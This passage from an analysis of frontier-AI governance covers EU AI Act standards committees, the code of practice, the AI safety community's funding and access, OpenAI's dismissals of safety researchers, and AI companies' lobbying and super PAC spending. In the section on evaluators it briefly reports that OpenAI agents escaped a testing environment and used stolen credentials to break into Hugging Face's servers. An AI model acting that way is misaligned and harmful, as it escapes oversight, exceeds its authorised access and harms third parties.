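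A JTC 21 working group drafts each standard. CEN and CENELEC then invite public comments, and their members, the national standards bodies, normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the result against the act and, if it approves, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties the standard covers. A company can comply another way, but without that presumption. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call these "harmonized" standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the act.

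The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers how companies manage quality. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The duties it supports do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

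The standards that the Commission requested from JTC 21 cover high-risk systems, not frontier models as such. They affect a lab mainly when someone builds its model into a high-risk product. JTC 21 is therefore better evidence of how companies influence technical rules in general than of who governs frontier AI.

### Members and votes on the European committee

Experts in JTC 21's working groups work by consensus and represent themselves and their employers. National delegations cast the votes and take their positions from "mirror committees" at home. EU law also guarantees a non-voting place to four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Seven Commission officials take part as non-voting observers.

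CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who appeared to be members. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143.

| Type of member | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
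| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unstated | 29 | 20% |

The group's best-known figure, that business holds 55 percent of the places, counts corporations and consultancies together. Combining them makes sense if the consultants speak for technology companies, as some of the group's sources alleged. But outsiders cannot check whether they do, because consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

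Google is the only frontier lab named in the count, with at least one current employee, or less than 1 percent of the 143. Adding four people from Microsoft and two from Amazon, which build their own models and have invested in labs, brings the total to seven, or 5 percent. IBM and Huawei had four each, and more than half of the corporate members represented European companies. The report names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI on JTC 21, although Meta sat on the British mirror committee. Even if large technology companies dominate this committee, most of them are not the leading developers of frontier AI.

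The count is rough. It relies on what people say about themselves online, and the Commission put the real number of experts above 200. The report's figures for American companies are also slightly inconsistent. It says these companies supplied nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate members, which would be at most 13, but it lists at least 14 of their current employees.

The European Commission has given two different descriptions of the balance between industry and other participants. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. For the second description it relied on a March 2025 questionnaire, whose results can only be seen with a login. The difference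 may be mostly due to how participants are classified. If the 24 consultants count as independents, industry's share in the campaigners' data falls from 55 to 38 percent. Company employees may also have been less likely to answer the questionnaire.

A large company can also have more influence than head counts show, because a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. One expert described hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, and later realizing that they all had the same line manager. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but industry often has a majority on those committees too. It held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee and more than half the seats on the French and British committees. Only two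 of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, the committees are a good example of Cairney's closed community within a wide network.

### The international committee and the dispute over risk

According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards where suitable ones exist. Many of these come from SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Each member country has one vote in SC 42, cast through its national standards body.

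No current count of SC 42's members by type seems to exist. The latest ISO figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find come from a 2004 study of all ISO standards, in which industry and consultants made up about half of participants and nongovernmental organizations made up 3 percent. When the observatory published its report in January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards for which JTC 21's public progress chart listed an editor.

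Large American companies wanted Europe to use one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, as the AI Act's standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited it at SC 42 and also edited the corresponding European item. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organization, whereas the act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert on both committees feared that the standard would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fit, which led to EN 18286.

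The companies lost on the main point, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year and some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate. Other groups also influenced the outcome. The small-business organization SBS chaired the working group responsible for the standard, and the consumer organization ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Companies had the advantage of writing the first text, but the Commission used its power to refuse it.

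### The consortium around the American institute

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's harmonized standards for frontier models. Its nearest counterpart to JTC 21 is a consortium that the Commerce Department launched for its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, with more than 200 members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined, along with many other companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST listed the members by name but did not publish a breakdown by type. Members sign research agreements and contribute expertise to NIST's guidance, but NIST decides what to publish.

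The government has also changed the consortium's agenda on its own authority. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from them and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". The changes matched the new president's priorities and suggest that the consortium does not control its own work.

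### The builders' knowledge and the cost of taking part

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that writing standards requires detailed technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of standards. This argument is strongest for a new technology. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, points out that the AI Act calls for standards in areas where no state of the art exists, so the people building the systems may be the only ones with relevant experience. Smith also describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

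Part of the work is not technical, however. A standard on bias has to settle, at least implicitly, how much bias is acceptable, and an engineer at Microsoft has no special authority on that. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) accepts that standards are useful for technical detail but objects to leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organizations. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks industry's most important victory was convincing legislators that the problem was technical.

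The need for expertise does not explain the secrecy either. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. But a rule could require experts to name their employers and clients without excluding anyone. The Commission said only that it would need to assess how such a rule would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

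Participation is expensive and time-consuming for anyone without an employer who benefits from it. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and national bodies charge membership fees. One nonprofit expert waited nine months for access to documents, and Giorgi described combining members' feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. The EU pays the four official interest organizations about €4.2 million a year on average, and a Commission evaluation found that this covered most of their costs. But the money is for work on standards in every subject, not only AI, and the trade unions' share is only €366,000. The environmental organization seems to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

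These organizations have still gained some role in the process. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC (2025) reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, unions and small businesses.

Delays then led CEN and CENELEC to narrow the process. In October 2025 they called for a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. The working groups and the public can still comment. But if the national bodies approve a draft at the public comment stage, it skips the formal vote, and any comments are held for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine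 consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Limiting the group to already-active experts will also tend to favor those who could afford to take part earlier.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the committee's secrecy and balance. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later she publicly asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see finished harmonized standards. It did not decide whether that right extends to minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter (European Ombudsman,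 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

For frontier models, the AI Act relies on a code of practice. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code describes how to meet these duties. Until a harmonized standard exists, companies can sign the code and follow it to show compliance. Those that refuse have the same duties but must show compliance by other means.

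The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause in training more powerful models, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part. Participants could comment on drafts in writing and attend general meetings. A separate series of workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs was open only to companies that provide general-purpose models.

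The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The workshops support that conclusion, but they do not show that providers dictated the text, because the chairs wrote it and outsiders could read the drafts. Anyone can compare the versions of November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 with the final code of July 10, 2025, but nobody outside the government and a few companies can do the same with the White House's review framework.

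The early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks, which companies must examine. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Companies still had to examine four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Civil rights groups objected to the change. The shorter list is closer to the labs' own safety policies, but it also matches Bengio's long-standing concerns, so the change alone cannot show who was responsible for it.

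OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The labs disagreed about the code, and evidently not all of them got what they wanted.

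The Commission has endorsed the code, and the act allows it to go further by giving the code "general validity" throughout the EU. In February 2026 Anjinho opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and guidelines on the act, and asked how the Commission would decide whether to grant general validity, Digital Policy Alert reported. She also asked about the rules on reporting energy consumption. When she closed what appears to be the same inquiry on October 8, she encouraged the Commission to fulfill the act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

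### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join. The forum publishes papers on testing models and managing severe risks, and its members exchange information about security flaws and threats. Its membership is far more closed than JTC 21's, but it has no public authority, and no government appears to have adopted any of its documents as a rule or official standard.

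Individual labs' practices have influenced official rules more clearly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar safety frameworks. The EU code then made this its first safety commitment, requiring signatories with the most capable models to write a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office. Some of the experts interviewed in early 2024 had expected voluntary measures to become the starting point for law.

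The labs supplied the format, but the code also commits them to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, to have outside evaluators test their models.

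## Where AI safety organizations stand: insiders or challengers

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a loss of human control. Some work at labs, and others want governments to stop the labs' most ambitious projects. The community overlaps only partly with AI ethics, which has focused on discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use.

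If a closed group governs frontier AI, many of its specialists come from the AI safety community. But safety advocates are also among the labs' most persistent critics, so their presence in Washington could be evidence either that the group is closed or that it isn't.

### Donor-funded staff in government

In autumn 2023, a young nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen people to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). A 1970 law lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Horizon's first funding of nearly $3 million came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main funders are Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to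 decide where giving does the most good. Many of the movement's members worry that AI could end humanity.

The fellows were well placed. Three of the four senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums (Heinrich, Rounds and Young) had a fellow, and at least two fellows attended the first forum. Senator Blumenthal, who was then proposing licenses for companies that work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

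Some of these placements mattered less than they seem to. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. But offices have a reason to play down the role of a donor-funded fellow, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

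Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program does not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot added that fellows and offices choose each other and set their own agenda, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows had worked at labs, but in his experience former lab employees could be quite critical of the companies.

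Politico also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's assurances are a good answer to the charge that donors direct the fellows, but a weaker one to the worry about shared assumptions, because a program that attracts people with one outlook can spread it without instructing anyone.

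Horizon has grown since then. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, shows that it received $30.1 million in grants from 2022 through 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 47 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which largely pass on gifts from donors they do not have to name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the total came from people with a stake in AI.

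The program also outlasted the change of president. A job listing at Rutgers names the White House, the Commerce Department and the Department of War among the places that have taken fellows. In the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting for a second program, which places experienced professionals in executive branch offices "as soon as possible", according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's stated reason, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), was a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. Many past fellows have remained in policy or public service, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to interest donors, puts the share at 100 percent.

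### Research grants and ties to the labs

Open Philanthropy also funded several of the think tanks that advise Washington on AI. Politico listed these grants, among others:

| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch, then 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 |
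| RAND, for work on AI | $5.5 million | 2023 |
| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | 2023 |

The grantmaker now calls itself Coefficient Giving, according to GiveWell, a charity evaluator it supports. By March 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI fund had made more than 480 grants, according to a copy of the fund's page at Longterm Wiki.

Personal ties to Anthropic were closer than the grants suggest. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. RAND said it had reviewed that position for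 conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest.

People in this network could reach officials privately. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said that about 40 congressional staff members from both parties had received it. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because it was unfinished. That October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of the month.

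Few outsiders get access like this, but it did not bring lasting results. Congress never adopted licensing, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order.

It is also unclear whether the network was working for the labs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so licenses would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules aimed at frontier models would instead burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. The labs disagreed with each other about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition suggests that Open Philanthropy's network was not promoting licenses on Anthropic's behalf.

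Specialists outside the network also had access to Congress. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji considered this alliance badly outmatched in money and organization.

### Evaluators and the case against voluntary testing

Independent evaluators depend on the labs more directly than think tanks do. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave, needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal records. METR's most prominent investigation of 2026 came at the invitation of OpenAI, which revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. METR published a detailed report in late August. An evaluator in this position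 can publish embarrassing findings, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, but it has to consider whether labs will invite it again.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that the whole system of testing can help companies avoid binding rules. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished avoiding an existing law, as with file-sharing software, from changing what the law will be, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge contend that safety techniques can also change what the law will be.

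Yew and Judge argue that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which supports "if-then commitments" to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Companies also call the science of testing "nascent", which supports waiting before passing laws. In their account, governments, universities and nonprofits then help the science mature, sometimes with the companies' money, and their participation makes the voluntary system look trustworthy. Yew and Judge compare this to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds.

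They have good examples of the second step. In 2023 OpenAI told a federal agency that government should focus on developing better evaluations. In 2024, writing about the California safety bill SB 1047, Dario Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

Yew and Judge make a similar argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, models judge outputs against written principles, which reduces the need for human reviewers. An archive unit of the European Parliament described the method as if it ensured the system would follow its rules. Officials who believe that have less reason to ask who checked the system and who is liable if it fails.

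Yew and Judge are more convincing on how safety research could delay regulation than on whether it has. They do not identify a legislator who dropped a rule because of an evaluation, and they say the techniques may work as advertised. The first two steps of their argument are also compatible, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too crude to put into a statute. In Europe, safety work contributed to regulation, because labs' voluntary safety frameworks became the model for commitments in the code of practice.

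Yew and Judge cite a 2024 paper by Karnofsky for the idea of if-then commitments. The funder's former chief executive thus helped spread the form of self-regulation that several labs adopted. Yet some of the criticism comes from within the AI safety community. Yew and Judge both belong to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded to work on AI safety. They call the companies' strategy "backburning", after the firefighters' practice of setting a controlled fire to stop a larger one, and credit the metaphor to Stephen Casper, another safety researcher.

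Critics outside the AI safety community tend to object to its whole subject. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, warns that the label can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety", and considers governments and corporations the dominant voices in the debate. Making evaluators fully independent of the labs would not answer that objection, because they would still test for catastrophes and leave other harms to others.

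### Campaigns aimed at the public

Two statements from 2023 show how the community divides. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training, which Bengio signed but Altman and Amodei did not. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but asked for no specific action. Altman and Amodei both signed it.

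Some groups have kept asking for more than the labs will accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to halt the development of AI much more capable than people, yet its head took part in Senator Schumer's AI forums. The Center for AI Safety's political arm is connected to a funder with ties to labs, but it cosponsored SB 1047, a bill to impose binding rules that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

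Other groups try to win over voters. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic has helped fund the group, so the project is not a challenge to all the labs. Members of Congress have taken up similar language, and in September a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

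Public campaigns count against the theory that safety groups belong to a monopoly. The insiders in nuclear power and pesticides benefited when the public took little interest, so they had no reason to frighten it. People usually appeal to a wider audience when they are losing in a smaller one. But an organization can appeal to both audiences at once, and a lab that helps pay for a campaign may be trying to beat other labs.

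### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

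Chan (2026) reported both accounts for the Associated Press on October 9, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe what the researchers had done. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details.

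Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

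Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke the rules. On either account, OpenAI decided what its staff could tell the evaluator it had invited in, and judged whether they had broken the rules. The researchers appealed to bodies within the same company. People in their position can know more about a model than any regulator does and still lose their access in a day.

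OpenAI had similar conflicts before. In 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling future systems, resigned that May. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere in the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI alone made that decision, though the reorganization may not have weakened the work.

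These disputes became public, however. Like Gofman and Tamplin in the nuclear debate, the OpenAI researchers had standing as insiders, and their complaint reached the national press within days. Leike left for a rival lab, Anthropic. Removing critics from a lab does not prevent competitors from hiring them or reporters from interviewing them.

### Common fears and conflicting demands

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, summed up the safety network's message to legislators in 2023 as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." That is unfair to many of the people involved, but it describes a policy image that could close a subsystem to outsiders. Legislators who believe that AI is both extremely dangerous and too difficult for anyone but specialists to understand have reason to leave it to the specialists. But someone who fears that a lab might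 cause a catastrophe also has good reason to want courts, legislatures and voters involved, and many safety groups have asked for this.

People from the AI safety community have had access to drafts, offices and laboratories, but the White House can dismiss those in government, as it did Collin Burns, and labs can dismiss those they employ. They therefore have too little power over decisions for the community to be a junior member of a monopoly. The community is also not a rival for control, because its members disagree about what to do with it. Some would settle for better testing, others want licenses or liability, and others want development to stop.

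The AI safety community is therefore too divided to count as one actor. Its fellows, think tanks and evaluators are insiders with little power to decide, while the groups that campaign for binding law or a halt are challengers. The two sides have shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which paid both for staff who worked quietly in Senate offices and for a group that later fought labs in California. Raji complained in 2023 that the network was "so homogenous in their ideology". Its members may have shared the same fears, but they already disagreed about what the labs should do.

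## Lobbying and campaign spending, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's money for Public First Action is part of a larger effort by AI companies, their executives and their investors to influence American policy. The law requires them to report some of this spending. Lobbying reports cover the cost of contacting officials, and election filings cover money spent on campaigns. These records are much better than the records of private meetings, but they contain little information about what the spending achieved.

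### What the filings disclose

Every quarter, a company with its own federal lobbyists reports roughly how much it spent on lobbying, who its lobbyists were, which subjects and bills they worked on, and which agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file separate reports on what each client paid them. Neither kind of report names the officials contacted or has to state what the company wanted, so an entry on AI safety could reflect a request for stricter or weaker rules. The reports generally leave out advertising, research grants, and advisers who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client. They also cover only federal lobbying, as Fortune (2026) points out, although some of the labs' main disputes have been over state laws.

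Election money goes largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors, and what they spend for or against each candidate, to the Federal Election Commission. Some nonprofits that work on political issues do not have to name their donors, so when one gives to a super PAC, the filing shows only the nonprofit's name.

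### Federal lobbying by six companies

The table shows each company's federal lobbying on all subjects, in millions of dollars. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.1 in nine months | 2.22 | — |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | — | Under 3.53 | 3.53 | — |
| Meta | — | — | 26.29 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
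| Google (Alphabet) | — | — | 13.10 | About 6.5 | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | 9.36 | About 5 | — |
| Nvidia | — | About 0.7 | 4.9 | 1.25 in April–June | — |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which reports Bloomberg's figures. OpenAI's figures through 2025 come from PowerMap (2026), the weakest of the sources. Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. For the first half of 2026, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives the Financial Times' totals for four of the companies. Meta's total combines quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure, the highest of any big technology company,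 comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the amounts Stan reported for the same companies total only $4.42 million. The two counts must include different things. POGO's may include some fees twice, because a company's own report should include what it pays outside firms, and those firms report the same fees. If the smaller total also grew by 23 percent, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

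Anthropic spent almost 17 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2023, and OpenAI spent more than eight times as much. Google and Microsoft spent about the same as in earlier years. Most of the growth therefore came from newer companies building a presence in Washington, but Meta spent more than twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

Meta's total is a poor measure of its lobbying on frontier AI because the reports do not break spending down by subject. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) links the industry's lobbying in early 2026 to court defeats over harm to children online. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, but they too lobby on subjects such as copyright, cloud computing and defense contracts.

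Anthropic's record lobbying budget did not prevent the government from imposing export controls on its models in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly to lobby on export controls, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The lobbying may still have helped to get the June controls lifted, but the filings do not show whether it did.

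### Spending on AI as a subject

Some analysts count only lobbying reports that mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Bloomberg Law's record for the fourth quarter. The two sources evidently use different methods, so comparing their totals would exaggerate the growth.

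Counts of lobbyists partly show who has access. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Thirty percent of them worked for software and services companies, and the rest for industries such as health care, finance and defense. Oprysko found more than 100 organizations hiring AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026. Issue One counted 307 lobbyists for the six companies in the table. Even if all of them worked on AI, they would equal less than 9 percent of Public Citizen's total.

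These numbers fit a wide issue network, but a hospital chain that lobbies on diagnostic software takes no part in deciding how the government tests frontier models. Thirty of the six companies' 307 lobbyists worked at firms that represented at least two of the companies, so a few people could carry the same message for several clients.

### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Public First formed in response and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC that mainly supports Democrats and another for Republicans. The writer Molly White tracks both groups in Tech Influence Watch, taking most of the data directly from the Federal Election Commission. The table uses the tracker's Citation Needed pages *Leading the Future*, with figures from November 2026, and *Public First*,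 with figures from October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the affiliated nonprofit; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million to the super PACs |
| Election spending | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
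| For Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against candidates | $8.2 million, all against one Democrat | $0.8 million, all against Republicans |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million, or 93 percent, of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising. The network had announced a total of more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total included affiliated groups, one of which, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

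It is harder to tell who pays for Public First than for Leading the Future, which discloses the donors behind its super PACs. In June, Public First's nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given only the original $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections, so Transformer concluded in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million the nonprofit had passed to super PACs came from other donors, whose names are secret. The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million more to the network's Democratic super PAC that spring. Transformer noted the irony of this secrecy, since Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more open.

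Anthropic's restriction also has less effect than it appears to, because a nonprofit that can pay for its policy work with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for elections.

OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that Brockman's donations are personal. Some of its staff disagree with him. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together gave more than $2 million to a Public First super PAC in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

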